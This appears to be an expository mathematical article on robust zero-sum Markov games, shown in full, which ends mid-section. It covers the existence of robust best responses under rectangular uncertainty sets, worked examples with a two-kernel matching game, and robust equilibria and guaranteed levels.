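# Robust best responses in zero-sum Markov games with adversarial dynamics: existence, double oracle methods and safe play

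## The game, the uncertain dynamics and a worked example

A zero-sum Markov game, which game theorists also call a stochastic game, models a contest between two players over time. The contest is always in some state, such as the positions and speeds of two racing cars. Both players act, and the state then changes, partly by chance. Whatever player 1 gains, player 2 loses.

The classical theory assumes that both players know exactly how the state changes. In practice they rely on a simulator or an estimate from limited data, and a policy that does well in the simulator can do badly outside it. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) was motivated by autonomous car racing, where this gap is common. Robust versions of the game replace the single known transition rule with a set of possible rules, and a policy's value is what it earns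 under the worst rule in the set.

### The game with known dynamics

The game has finitely many states. In state s, players 1 and 2 simultaneously choose actions a and b, respectively. Player 1 receives a reward r(s, a, b) between 0 and 1, player 2 loses the same amount, and the game moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, b). P is the transition kernel, or the dynamics.

There are two common ways to add up the rewards. With a horizon H, play stops after H steps and the return is the plain sum. With a discount factor 0 ≤ γ < 1, play never stops and a reward received after t steps is multiplied by γ^t, so the total cannot exceed 1/(1−γ). Some authors instead use the long-run average reward per step, which is harder to handle. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Stochastic game*, the known proofs that stationary optimal strategies exist for this case assume ergodicity,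 which roughly means that the starting state has no effect on the long-run behavior of the chain of states.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Player 1 uses policy π and player 2 uses policy ν, and J(π, ν, P) is player 1's expected return under kernel P. A policy is stationary if its probabilities depend only on the current state; with a finite horizon they usually depend on the step as well. A mixed action is a probability distribution over actions. Players need mixed actions because they move at the same time. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, an opponent who can predict each move wins every round.

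If player 2 commits to ν, player 1 faces a Markov decision process, the one-player counterpart of the game. Its rewards and kernel are those of the game, averaged over player 2's actions using ν's probabilities. A policy that earns player 1 the most in this process is a best response to ν.

The other basic notion is the value. In a one-shot game with a finite table of payoffs, if both players may randomize, the largest expected payoff that player 1 can guarantee equals the smallest expected payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1. That common number is the value of the table. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, extended this equality to games that move from state to state. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe Shapley's model as the first general dynamic model of a game and credit him with proving that it has a stationary equilibrium, a pair of stationary policies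 from which neither player gains by deviating.

Shapley's argument is also a recipe for computing the value. Start with any guess f(s) at what each state is worth to player 1. For each state, write down the table whose entry for actions a and b is

r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) f(s′), summed over next states s′,

and take the value of that table as the new guess for the state. One round of this brings any two guesses closer together by a factor of at least γ. Repeated rounds therefore converge to a single f, whatever the start. The chapter *Discounted Stochastic Games* gives the proof that this f is the value of the whole game, and that a player who mixes optimally in each state's final table plays optimally in the game.

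### Letting the dynamics vary

Write P⁰ for the nominal model, the one kernel that somebody has built or estimated. The uncertainty set U contains P⁰ and all the other kernels that the modeller regards as possible. Nature is an imagined adversary that picks one of them. Against an opponent who plays ν, the robust value of π for player 1 is

min J(π, ν, P) over all kernels P in U,

and a robust best response to ν is a policy π that makes this number as large as possible.

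Most authors build U from a small set around each next-state distribution. *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (Zhou and Wei, 2026) uses all distributions within a distance σ of the nominal one, so σ = 0 gives the ordinary game. A common choice of distance is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. This equals the amount of probability that has to move to turn one list into the other. If the nominal probabilities are 0.6 for a good state and 0.4 for a bad one, a radius of 0.1 lets Nature move 0.1 from the good state to the bad one, making them equally likely. Another common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the logarithms of the probabilities.

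*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) uses intervals instead. Each transition probability has a lower and an upper bound, for instance from a confidence interval, and Nature may choose any distribution within these bounds. The paper also requires that a lower bound be zero only if the upper bound is zero, so every kernel in the set allows the same transitions and only their probabilities are uncertain.

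The return a player can guarantee also depends on whether Nature picks one kernel for the whole game or may pick a new one at every step. Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a one-player example with two kernels. The player alternates forever between a neutral state and either a good state (reward 1) or a bad one (reward 0). Under one kernel, action 1 always leads to the good state and action 2 to the bad one; under the other kernel, it is the reverse. The best stationary policy in the worst case is to toss a fair coin at every visit to the neutral state, for a return of ½γ/(1−γ²), or about 2.37 when γ = 0.9. But a player with a memory can toss the coin once, see where the action leads, and then always take the good action. That raises the return to γ(½ + γ²/(1−γ²)), or about 4.29. The whole gain comes from learning which kernel Nature picked, so it disappears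 if Nature may switch kernels between visits.

### What Nature may coordinate

An uncertainty set U is rectangular if Nature chooses separately for each state and each pair of actions. Formally, U is the product of sets U(s, a, b), so Nature can give every action pair its own worst next-state distribution. The term in the literature is "(s,a)-rectangular", where a stands for the joint action.

In an s-rectangular set, Nature still chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different action pairs within a state may depend on one another. For each state, Nature picks a table with one next-state distribution per action pair from a set of allowed tables. For example, a bad distribution for one action pair may be available only with a good distribution for another. *Roping in Uncertainty* (McMahan, Artiglio and Xie, 2024) defines both rectangular and s-rectangular sets for Markov games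 and treats the first as a special case of the second.

The difference shows in how one computes a robust value. Let V(s) be the robust value of the pair (π, ν) from state s. For a rectangular set,

V(s) = Σ π(a | s) ν(b | s) [ r(s, a, b) + γ min Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′) ],

where the outer sum runs over action pairs and the minimum over U(s, a, b). Zhou and Wei's definition has this form, without the discount factor and worked backwards from the last step. For an s-rectangular set the minimum moves to the front and runs over U(s), the tables on offer in state s:

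V(s) = min Σ π(a | s) ν(b | s) [ r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′) ].

In the rectangular case, Nature acts as if it sees both actions before choosing the distribution of the next state. In the s-rectangular case, Nature knows the players' probabilities but must choose one transition table before either player draws an action, so mixing can give a player some protection from Nature as well as from the opponent.

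Some natural sets are of neither kind. If one unknown friction coefficient affects the cars in every state, Nature cannot make the road slippery in one corner and dry in the next. This restriction keeps the worst case realistic but makes the computation much harder. Grand-Clément shows that for general convex sets, even evaluating the worst-case return of a single fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known or expected. This is a large part of why the literature relies so heavily on rectangular sets, even where they let Nature combine transitions that would not occur together in any single physical system.

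### The matching game

The following game is small enough to work out by hand. It is adapted from a counterexample in Roch and Wang's *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (2026), with their parameter ε set to 0.2.

Play starts in a state s, where each player picks 1 or 2. The game then moves to a good state G or a bad state B and stays there. Player 1 receives a reward of 1 in G and 0 in B. If the players pick different numbers, the game always goes to B, so player 1 wants to match and player 2 wants to avoid a match. The probability that a match leads to G depends on the transition kernel. Under K1, the pair (1,1) leads to G with probability 1 and (2,2) leads to it with probability 0.2. K2 swaps these two probabilities.

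The payoff is the probability of reaching G, which equals the long-run average reward that Roch and Wang use to score the game. A two-step horizon gives the same number, and discounting multiplies it by γ/(1−γ), which doesn't change how policies compare.

Let p be the probability that player 1 picks 1, and q the probability that player 2 does. Both pick 1 with probability pq and both pick 2 with probability (1−p)(1−q). The payoffs are therefore

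- under K1: pq + 0.2(1−p)(1−q)
- under K2: 0.2pq + (1−p)(1−q)

If the players know that K1 holds, this is an ordinary game. Player 1 earns q by picking 1 and 0.2(1−q) by picking 2. These are equal at q = 1/6, where every policy is a best response. For larger q the best response is to pick 1, and for smaller q it is to pick 2. By the same calculation, player 1 makes player 2 indifferent with p = 1/6, and the value of the game is 1/6. Under K2 the value is again 1/6, but both players now pick 1 with probability 5/6. A player who knows the kernel can therefore secure 1/6 in either case, but needs nearly opposite policies in the two cases.

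Nature now chooses from the set {K1, K2}. If both players always pick 1, the payoff is 1 under K1 and 0.2 under K2, so the robust value of this pair of policies for player 1 is 0.2. If both toss a fair coin, the payoff is 0.3 under either kernel, so the robust value is 0.3.

The set {K1, K2} is s-rectangular because only state s has uncertain transitions. It is not rectangular, because nature can spoil (1,1) only by making (2,2) certain to succeed, and vice versa. Roch and Wang define their games with rectangular sets, so their counterexample falls outside their definition. The smallest rectangular set containing K1 and K2 adds two kernels, K3 and K4, which are the remaining combinations of the same probabilities. The table gives the probability of reaching G.

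| Actions of players 1 and 2 | K1 | K2 | K3 | K4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 and 2, or 2 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

K4 is the important addition because player 1's payoff under it, 0.2[pq + (1−p)(1−q)], is never higher than under any of the other three kernels. When both players toss fair coins, player 1's robust value drops from 0.3 under {K1, K2} to 0.1 under the enlarged set.

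The uncertainty set can also include the values in between, so that each kind of match succeeds with any probability from 0.2 to 1. This does not change the worst case for a fixed pair of policies, because an average of payoffs is never below the smallest of them. The larger set is a total-variation ball of radius 0.4 around a nominal model in which either kind of match succeeds with probability 0.6, with no uncertainty about mismatches. It does not meet He and Parker's condition, because the probability of landing in B after a match ranges from 0 to 0.8.

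### Whose worst case, and three questions

So far Nature has worked against player 1. There are two ways to treat player 2, and they lead to different games.

In a shared-payoff robust game, a single Nature works against player 1, and player 2 gains exactly what player 1 loses, so the uncertainty only helps player 2. Zhou and Wei, like He and Parker, define the zero-sum case this way, and they give the example of a defender facing an attacker while equipment may fail in uncertain ways.

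In a player-specific robust game, each player prepares for the kernel that is worst for that player. Zhang and colleagues use this model, with Nature playing against each player separately. The two robust values then need not sum to zero. When both players in the matching game always pick 1, player 1's worst kernel is K2, which gives player 1 a robust value of 0.2. Player 2's worst kernel is K1, under which the match is certain, so player 2's robust value is −1. Roch and Wang note that, in general, opposed rewards do not guarantee a zero-sum robust game, but in the matching game they give player 2 exactly minus player 1's robust value, which is the shared-payoff reading.

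Three questions about these games are easy to run together, and the answer to one does not settle the others.

Under fairly mild assumptions, player 1 has a robust best response to a fixed policy ν of player 2, meaning a policy that achieves the highest robust value against ν. This needs proof because player 1 has infinitely many mixed policies, and their robust values might approach a limit that no policy reaches.

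A robust equilibrium is a pair of policies, each a robust best response to the other. Even if every policy has a robust best response, such a pair may not exist, because both conditions must hold at once. Roch and Wang built their example to show that this can happen.

What can a player guarantee against everyone? Here player 1 makes no assumption about the opponent and looks for the policy π with the largest

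min J(π, ν, P) over all opponent policies ν and all kernels P in U.

This minimum is the guaranteed level of π, and safe play means choosing π to maximise it. A best response to one particular ν may have a very low guaranteed level. In the matching game, if player 2 always picks 1, player 1's robust best response is also to always pick 1, which gives a robust value of 0.2. But that policy earns nothing against an opponent who switches to 2.

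## Why a best policy exists against a fixed opponent and the worst dynamics

With a rectangular uncertainty set, player 1 has a policy that attains the best robust value against a fixed opponent. This policy can be deterministic, choosing one fixed action in each state, and a finite game has only finitely many such policies. For example, a game with 10 states and 3 actions per state has 3^10, or 59,049.

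The proof below first turns the game into a problem with a single decision maker, then follows Grand-Clément's argument for that case.

### What the theorem assumes and claims

The discounted version of the theorem has four assumptions:

1. The game has finitely many states, each player has finitely many actions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.
2. The discount factor γ is below 1.
3. The uncertainty set U is rectangular, so it is a product of sets U(s, a, b), and each of these is non-empty and compact.
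4. Player 2 follows a fixed stationary policy ν.

A set of probability distributions over finitely many states is compact if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. Compactness ensures that the set contains a worst distribution for Nature to choose. Finite sets are compact, and so are He and Parker's intervals and total-variation balls that include their boundary. The sets need not be convex, so they may leave out averages of their members.

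Write J_s(π, ν, P) for player 1's expected return when play starts in state s. Under the four assumptions, player 1 has a stationary policy π*, with a single action for each state, such that

min J_s(π*, ν, P) ≥ min J_s(π, ν, P), with both minima over P in U,

for every starting state s and every policy π of player 1. "Every policy" includes policies that mix and policies that use the full record of past states and of both players' past actions. So the theorem claims more than existence: the same π* is best from every starting state, and it needs neither randomness nor memory.

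To compute π*, player 1 must know ν, the probabilities with which player 2 chooses each action. Player 1 does not see which action player 2 has drawn until both players have moved.

### Making the opponent part of the environment

With ν fixed, player 1 faces a one-player problem with the averaged kernel

P_ν(s′ | s, a) = Σ ν(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b), summed over player 2's actions b.

The rewards average in the same way. In the robust game, P ranges over U, so the averaged kernel P_ν ranges over some set U_ν. The rest of the proof requires U_ν to be rectangular from player 1's point of view, meaning that nature can choose P_ν(· | s, a) separately for each state s and each action a of player 1.

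It can, because P_ν(· | s, a) depends only on the distributions P(· | s, a, b) for that particular s and a. Two different pairs (s, a) use two separate blocks of distributions, and Nature chooses freely within each block. U_ν is therefore the product of the sets

U_ν(s, a) = { Σ ν(b | s) p_b, with each p_b taken from U(s, a, b) }.

Each of these sets is also compact, because averaging with fixed weights is continuous and continuous maps preserve compactness.

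The matching game shows the product structure. Player 2 picks 1 with probability q, and player 1 cares about the probability of reaching the good state G after each action:

| Kernel | G after player 1 picks 1 | G after player 1 picks 2 |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | q | 0.2(1−q) |
| K2 | 0.2q | 1−q |
| K3 | q | 1−q |
| K4 | 0.2q | 0.2(1−q) |

Each action has two possible success probabilities, and all four combinations appear in the table. If Nature had only K1 and K2, two combinations would be missing, and the set would not be rectangular even with the opponent fixed.

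This step also relies on ν having no memory. If player 2's draw depended on earlier moves, the current state would no longer contain all the information relevant to what comes next. An opponent who draws a whole policy at the start and keeps to it has this kind of memory, so the theorem as stated does not cover that opponent.

### The robust Bellman operator

Let f(s) be a guess at what state s is worth to player 1. The robust Bellman operator T turns this guess into a new one:

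(T f)(s) = max over a of Σ ν(b | s) [ r(s, a, b) + γ min Σ p(s′) f(s′) ],

where the first sum runs over b and the minimum over p in U(s, a, b). For each action pair, Nature picks the next-state distribution with the lowest average of f. Player 1 then picks the action with the highest total. Shapley's recipe from the previous section required the value of a whole table of payoffs in each state, because both players were still choosing. With ν fixed, player 1 only has to find the largest number in a list.

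The maximum is over single actions, and letting player 1 mix them would not raise it. Nature's minimum for one action pair does not depend on how often player 1 plays any other pair, so each action has a fixed value. A mixed action earns an average of these values, which cannot exceed the largest.

The operator also brings any two guesses closer together. Take guesses f and g that differ by at most d in every state. Then f is never more than d above g, so for any distribution p the average of f is at most d above the average of g. The same holds for the smallest averages that Nature can reach. Multiplying by γ, averaging over b and taking the largest total over a gives

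(T f)(s) ≤ (T g)(s) + γd for every s.

The same argument works with f and g swapped, so T f and T g differ by at most γd. T is therefore a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, exactly one function v* satisfies T v* = v*, and applying T repeatedly to any starting guess converges to v*.

So far v* is only the solution of an equation. The remaining steps show that it is also the best robust value player 1 can reach.

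### A policy that earns at least v*

Let π* choose, in each state s, an action that attains the maximum in (T v*)(s). Such an action always exists because there are finitely many actions. A policy of this kind is called greedy with respect to v*.

Let P be any kernel in U. Suppose that play from s stops after n steps and that player 1 then receives a final reward equal to v* at the state reached, discounted like any other reward. For n = 0, the total is v*(s). Going from n to n+1 replaces this final reward with one more step of play and a final reward of v* at the next state. Because π* is greedy, the replacement would be worth exactly v* at the current state if Nature used the distributions that are worst against v*. Under P it is worth at least as much, so the expected total never falls as n grows.

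The final payoff is at most 1/(1−γ) and is multiplied by γ^n, so its contribution vanishes as n goes to infinity. This leaves the ordinary return, so J_s(π*, ν, P) ≥ v*(s) for every P in U.

The argument does not require Nature to use the same P at every step, so π* secures v*(s) even if Nature chooses each kernel based on the full history of play.

### A kernel under which nobody earns more

For each state and action pair, U(s, a, b) is compact, so it contains a distribution under which v* has the lowest average. We choose one such distribution for each pair and combine them into one kernel P̃, which belongs to U because U is rectangular. We then hold P̃ fixed.

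Under P̃, the minimum in the Bellman equation disappears, because P̃ already attains it:

v*(s) = max over a of Σ ν(b | s) [ r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P̃(s′ | s, a, b) v*(s′) ].

This is the ordinary optimality equation for a decision problem with known dynamics, and v* solves it. The final-payment argument now gives an upper bound. Whatever action player 1 takes in state s, one more step of play followed by a payment of v* is worth at most v*(s). So the expected total never rises as n grows, and no policy earns more than v*(s) under P̃. Remembering the past doesn't help, because with a known kernel and a memoryless opponent, the future depends only on the current state.

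Putting the two halves together, for any policy π of player 1:

min J_s(π, ν, P) ≤ J_s(π, ν, P̃) ≤ v*(s) ≤ min J_s(π*, ν, P).

The first inequality holds because P̃ is one of the kernels over which the minimum is taken. This proves the theorem. Setting π = π* in the chain also shows that the robust value of π* is v*(s).

The single kernel P̃ can rule out every better policy, even though it is chosen before π is named and need not be the worst kernel for π. It is only the worst against v*. For example, suppose a two-step problem without discounting has a first move that leads to state x with any probability between 0.2 and 0.8, and otherwise to state y. In x, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives 0, while y always gives 0.5. Under the best play, x is worth 1, so P̃ sends the game to x with probability 0.2 and player 1 earns 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. A policy that takes action 2 in x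 earns 0.4 under P̃. The worst kernel for that policy instead sends the game to x with probability 0.8, where the policy earns only 0.1. The proof doesn't need this worst case, because a return of 0.4 under one permitted kernel already shows that the policy's robust value is below 0.6.

Grand-Clément explains the result through the order of moves. Since Nature can minimise separately for each state and action, it gains nothing from seeing player 1's policy first. Player 1's best worst-case return therefore equals the lowest return Nature could hold player 1 to by announcing a kernel in advance. Proofs of such equalities usually rely on minimax theorems, which require convex sets. Grand-Clément constructs P̃ instead, so he does not need convexity for rectangular sets.

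For a rectangular set, the robust value is the same whether or not Nature may switch kernels during play. The proof shows that π* guarantees at least v* even if Nature switches, and that player 1 can get at most v* against the fixed kernel P̃. The two values differed in Grand-Clément's two-kernel example from the previous section, where the set is not rectangular. The smallest rectangular set containing those two kernels also contains one under which both actions lead to the bad state and every policy, with or without memory, earns nothing.

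### The matching game against a fair coin

In the rectangular version of the matching game, K4 is always the worst kernel for player 1, so it is the frozen kernel for every q. Picking 1 gives player 1 a robust value of 0.2q, and picking 2 gives 0.2(1−q), so the best robust value is 0.2 times the larger of q and 1−q.

If player 2 tosses a fair coin, q = 1/2 and both actions are worth 0.1. A policy that picks 1 with probability p earns

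0.1p + 0.1(1−p) = 0.1,

so every policy is a robust best response, including the two that do not mix. Against an opponent with q = 0.7, picking 1 is worth 0.14 and picking 2 is worth 0.06, and only the first is a best response. (With the smaller set {K1, K2} mixing does matter: against the fair coin either pure action has a robust value of only 0.1, compared with 0.3 for a coin toss.)

Applying the operator repeatedly leads to the same answer. The table shows the guesses after each round for γ = 0.9 and q = 1/2, starting from a guess of 0 for every state.

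| Rounds of T | State G | State B | Starting state s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 0 | 0.171 |
| Limit | 10 | 0 | 0.9 |

Each round multiplies the error in G by exactly 0.9, and the guess for s follows one round behind. The limit of 0.9 is the payoff of 0.1 times γ/(1−γ) = 9.

### Computing a robust best response

The proof also gives an algorithm, which applies T repeatedly until the guesses converge and then takes the greedy policy. Each round requires one small minimisation for each state and action pair. For a total-variation ball of radius σ, this can easily be done by hand by moving probability σ from the next states with the highest f, starting at the top, to the state with the lowest f.

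With rewards between 0 and 1 and an initial guess of 0, the error after n rounds is at most γ^n/(1−γ). For γ = 0.9, 66 rounds bring it below 0.01. The policy that is greedy with respect to the resulting guess may lose more than this. Grand-Clément bounds its loss by 2εγ/(1−γ), where ε is the error in the guess. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.18, while the game's return can be as high as 10.

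The operator can also test a policy from another source, such as a learning algorithm. The test applies T once to V, the policy's robust value from each state. If T V = V, the policy is a robust best response from every starting state. If T V exceeds V at some state, it is not, but because T is a contraction, no policy improves on V by more than the largest difference between T V and V, divided by 1−γ.

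If a policy fails the test, switching to the greedy action in any one state where T V exceeds V raises the policy's robust value there and lowers it nowhere. However, a single change may not raise the value from a particular starting state. Grand-Clément gives an example, without uncertainty, in which the player has to choose correctly in two successive states to reach the only reward. A policy that is wrong in both earns nothing from the start, and still earns nothing if only one mistake is corrected.

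Zhang and colleagues let the rewards vary together with the transitions. If Nature picks each reward separately from a compact set for each state and action pair, the same proof works, with the minimum inside the operator taken over rewards as well.

### A finite horizon

With a horizon of H steps there is no need for a fixed point. After the last step nothing remains to be earned, so set V_{H+1} = 0 and work backwards:

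V_h(s) = max over a of Σ ν_h(b | s) [ r(s, a, b) + min Σ p(s′) V_{h+1}(s′) ].

With H steps instead of infinitely many, the opponent's policy may depend on the step h, and so may player 1's best response. The greedy action at each step attains V_h, and the two arguments with final payments still apply. In the matching game with H = 2, state G is worth 1 at the second step, so V_1(s) is 0.2 times the larger of q and 1−q, as before.

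Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove the robust Bellman equation for a fixed policy by induction from the last step. At each step, they also prove that a single sequence of kernels, one per step, produces the robust value from every state and every remaining step. They build this sequence backwards, adding at each step the distributions that are worst against the values already computed. The state space may be infinite, but each player has finitely many actions.

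Backward induction also requires the uncertainty set to be a product over steps, as well as over states and actions. V_{h+1} changes from step to step, so the worst distribution for a given state and action pair can change too, and Nature must be free to choose a different one at each step. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Tabular Self-Play for Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning*, identify this separation between time steps as one of the properties that lead to the recursion. If a racing simulator has one wrong friction value that stays the same for the whole race, the recursion gives Nature more freedom than it has. V_1 is then still a return that player 1 can secure, but some other policy may secure more. Discounting over an infinite horizon avoids this problem because the same v* applies at every step, so the same kernel remains the worst.

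Grand-Clément treats the finite horizon as a special case of the discounted model. He gives each step its own copy of the state set, so play visits each copied state at most once, and rescales the rewards to undo the discounting. A stationary policy on the copies is then equivalent to a step-dependent policy on the original states.

### The same argument for player 2

Now player 1's policy π is fixed and player 2 responds. Player 2 tries to minimize player 1's return J, and Nature's objective depends on which of the two robust games they are playing.

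In the player-specific game, player 2 fears the kernel that makes J large. Reversing the sign of the rewards and exchanging the players' roles turns this into the problem already solved. The corresponding equation is

w(s) = min over b of Σ π(a | s) [ r(s, a, b) + γ max Σ p(s′) w(s′) ],

with the sum over a and the maximum over the distributions that player 2 considers possible. These need not be the ones that player 1 considers possible. Li and colleagues give each player a separate uncertainty set around the same nominal model, with its own radius. The theorem applies to each player separately, so different radii cause no difficulty.

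The shared-payoff game is even simpler. Nature also minimizes J there, so the maximum in the equation becomes a minimum, and player 2 and Nature act like one decision maker who picks both b and p. A best choice in each state exists because player 2 has finitely many actions and Nature's sets are compact.

Player 2 can have the same best response in both versions of the game but different expected losses. Suppose that player 1 picks 1 with probability 0.7 in the rectangular matching game. Player 2 should pick 2 in either version, which makes the probability of a match 0.3. In the shared-payoff game, the relevant kernel is K4 and player 2's expected loss is 0.06. In the player-specific game, the worst kernel for player 2 is K3, under which every match succeeds, so the expected loss is 0.3.

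### Who proved what

The single-agent result came long before the work on games. Grand-Clément traces robust decision processes to 1973, when Satia and Lave published a paper that *Roping in Uncertainty* lists among the first to use rectangular sets. The modern theory dates from 2005, when Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui published the papers that Blanchet and colleagues cite for the model. Grand-Clément's notes collect the argument used above: the contraction, the greedy policy and the frozen kernel that makes convexity unnecessary. The notes cover only one decision maker, so a game requires averaging over ν first.

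*Roping in Uncertainty* (McMahan et al.) describes that extra step as well known and cites Iyengar for it. Against a memoryless opponent, the best response is memoryless even when policies with memory are allowed, because the problem reduces to a robust decision process with one agent.

Kardeş and colleagues (2011) extended robustness to discounted Markov games and applied it to queueing systems. Zhang and colleagues then brought the model to multi-agent reinforcement learning. They give a Bellman-type equation in which each player maximises against the others' policies while Nature minimises state by state. Their existence result is for equilibria in finite games with compact uncertainty sets, and their algorithms handle only uncertain rewards.

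Later papers use Blanchet and colleagues' definition of a robust best response, which requires the policy to be best from every starting state. Li and colleagues credit them with proving that such a policy exists in the two-player zero-sum game, for all states and steps at once. The theorem Blanchet and colleagues state is that equilibria exist among any number of players, and the best-response result follows from it. Averaging over ν turns player 1's problem into a one-player game with a rectangular set, so the theorem applies, and an equilibrium of a one-player game is an optimal robust policy.

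### One policy for each opponent

The order of the quantifiers in the theorem matters: for every opponent policy ν, there is a policy π* such that no π has a higher robust value against ν. The operator T depends on ν, so v*, the greedy policy and, in general, the frozen kernel change when ν changes.

The robust best response can depend on the opponent, so the first two quantifiers cannot be exchanged to claim that one policy is a robust best response to every opponent. In the rectangular matching game, the only robust best response to an opponent who always picks 1 is to always pick 1, and the only one to an opponent who always picks 2 is to always pick 2. Choosing between 1 and 2 with a fair coin earns 0.1 against either opponent, half of what the best response to that opponent earns.

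## Two players who both want robustness: equilibria and guaranteed levels

Each player has a robust best response to a fixed opponent. The type of game, shared-payoff or player-specific, determines whether both players can play robust best responses to each other at the same time, and it also determines the value of the resulting policies.

### One shared payoff and a rectangular set

Suppose that play lasts H steps, that the set is rectangular and that its component sets are compact. Set V_{H+1} = 0 and work backwards. At step h, write down for each state s the table with entries

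Q_h(s, a, b) = r(s, a, b) + min Σ p(s′) V_{h+1}(s′), with the minimum over p in U(s, a, b),

and let V_h(s) be the value of this table. This is Shapley's recipe with one change, which rectangularity allows: each entry already contains Nature's worst choice before anyone solves the table.

Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, prove for total-variation balls that this recursion yields a robust equilibrium. Their proof works for any compact rectangular set. Let π* and ν* use optimal mixed actions from these tables in every state at every step. Assume that from step h+1 onwards π* earns at least V_{h+1} in the worst case, whatever player 2 does. Let player 2 use any mixed action at step h. Raising the value of every next state cannot lower the smallest average that Nature can reach, so each action pair is worth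 at least Q_h(s, a, b). Player 1's worst-case return is therefore at least the average of the table under the two mixed actions, which is at least V_h(s) because π* mixes optimally.

The same steps with the inequalities reversed show that no policy earns more than V_h(s) in the worst case against ν*. For the whole game this gives

min J(π, ν*, P) ≤ V_1(s) ≤ min J(π*, ν, P) for all policies π and ν,

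where both minima run over P in U. A pair with this property is a saddle point: neither player can improve the shared payoff in its own favour by deviating alone. With discounting, the recursion is again a contraction with factor γ.

In the rectangular matching game, the table has 0.2 for each match and 0 for each mismatch. The game's value is 0.1, and both players choose their actions by tossing a fair coin.

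Shared-payoff games with rectangular sets thus keep three properties of ordinary zero-sum games. All robust equilibria have the same value. Any equilibrium policy of player 1 forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy of player 2, so the players need not agree on which equilibrium to play. π* secures the value against every opponent and every kernel, so it has the highest possible guaranteed level.

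Player 2 gets a weaker guarantee from this. The policy ν* limits player 1's return under the worst kernel for player 1, but player 1 may get a higher return under the true kernel. For example, if both players toss fair coins in the matching game, player 1 earns 0.1 under K4 and 0.5 under K3. A player 2 who also wants protection from uncertain dynamics has to play the player-specific game.

Because player 1 can secure V_1 without knowing anything about the opponent, V_1 is a natural benchmark for learning. Lu and colleagues let a learner play many episodes under the nominal model against an opponent who may adapt between episodes. They sum the differences between V_1 and the robust value of the policies the players used in each episode. With their algorithm, this total grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average difference per episode tends to zero. The result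 requires that for every pair of policies some state has robust value zero, as the bad state B does in the matching game. They show that without a condition of this kind, every learner can fail even in one-player problems, because the worst kernel may lead to states that never come up in training. Zhou and Wei use the same benchmark and add that a small total does not guarantee that the two policies are close to an equilibrium. To establish that, one has to check separately how much each player could gain by deviating.

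### Nature as an extra player

He and Parker reach the robust value differently, by turning the robust game into an ordinary one. They add a state (s, a, b) for every state s and action pair (a, b). In state s both players move as before, and the game goes to the added state that records their actions. There player 1 does nothing, and Nature picks the next-state distribution from U(s, a, b). Nature and player 2 both want to minimize player 1's return, so they can act as one opponent.

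With interval uncertainty, Nature can choose from infinitely many distributions, but they form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. An average of fixed values is always lowest at some corner, so Nature can be limited to the corners, which makes the expanded game finite. In the matching game, Nature moves after (1,1) or (2,2) and chooses between success probabilities of 0.2 and 1. It always chooses 0.2.

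In practice, the algorithm doesn't have to build the expanded game. For each action pair it finds the worst distribution by sorting the next states by value, and then it solves one table per state by linear programming. He and Parker added this method to PRISM-games, a program for verifying properties of stochastic games. In their zero-sum benchmarks, some with more than two million states, the robust version took at most about twice as long as the ordinary one.

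Lu and colleagues warn against making Nature's choice part of player 2's simultaneous move, because the worst distribution may depend on player 1's action, which player 2 cannot see. The extra states solve this by giving Nature a separate turn after the players move.

He and Parker also prove that player 1's value stays the same if Nature instead commits to a kernel before anyone moves. The robust value is therefore the game's lowest ordinary value over all kernels in the set. In the matching game, the ordinary value is 1/6 under K1 and K2, 0.5 under K3 and 0.1 under K4, so the robust value is 0.1.

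He and Parker reserve "robust Nash equilibrium" for a pair of policies that remains an ordinary equilibrium under every kernel in the set, and they warn that such a pair may not exist. They also state that in zero-sum games this notion coincides with robust optimality. Taken literally, that statement is false in the matching game. Suppose each kind of match can succeed with any probability from 0.2 to 0.9, which satisfies their condition on intervals. The robust value is again 0.1, with both players flipping fair coins. But under the kernel where (1,1) succeeds with probability 0.9 and (2,2) with probability 0.2, player 1 earns 0.275 with the coin and 0.45 by always picking 1, so the fair coins are not an equilibrium. No other pair is an equilibrium under every kernel either, because in the only equilibrium under this kernel both players pick 1 with probability 2/11, and when the two success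 probabilities are swapped they do so with probability 9/11. The problem affects only the claim about equilibria, and the reduction still gives the correct robust value for player 1.

### When Nature cannot choose freely

With only K1 and K2 in the set, the shared-payoff game has no robust equilibrium. As before, p and q are the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 pick 1. The average of the payoffs under the two kernels is 0.6[pq + (1−p)(1−q)], and the payoff under K1 exceeds the payoff under K2 by 0.8(p+q−1). Player 1's robust value is therefore

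0.6[pq + (1−p)(1−q)] − 0.4|p+q−1|.

Suppose player 1 commits to p first. If player 2 always picks 1, Nature chooses K2 and player 1 gets 0.2p. If player 2 always picks 2, Nature chooses K1 and player 1 gets 0.2(1−p). No mixture of the two is better for player 2, so the guaranteed level of p is 0.2 times the smaller of p and 1−p. Player 1 can therefore guarantee at most 0.1, by choosing p = 1/2.

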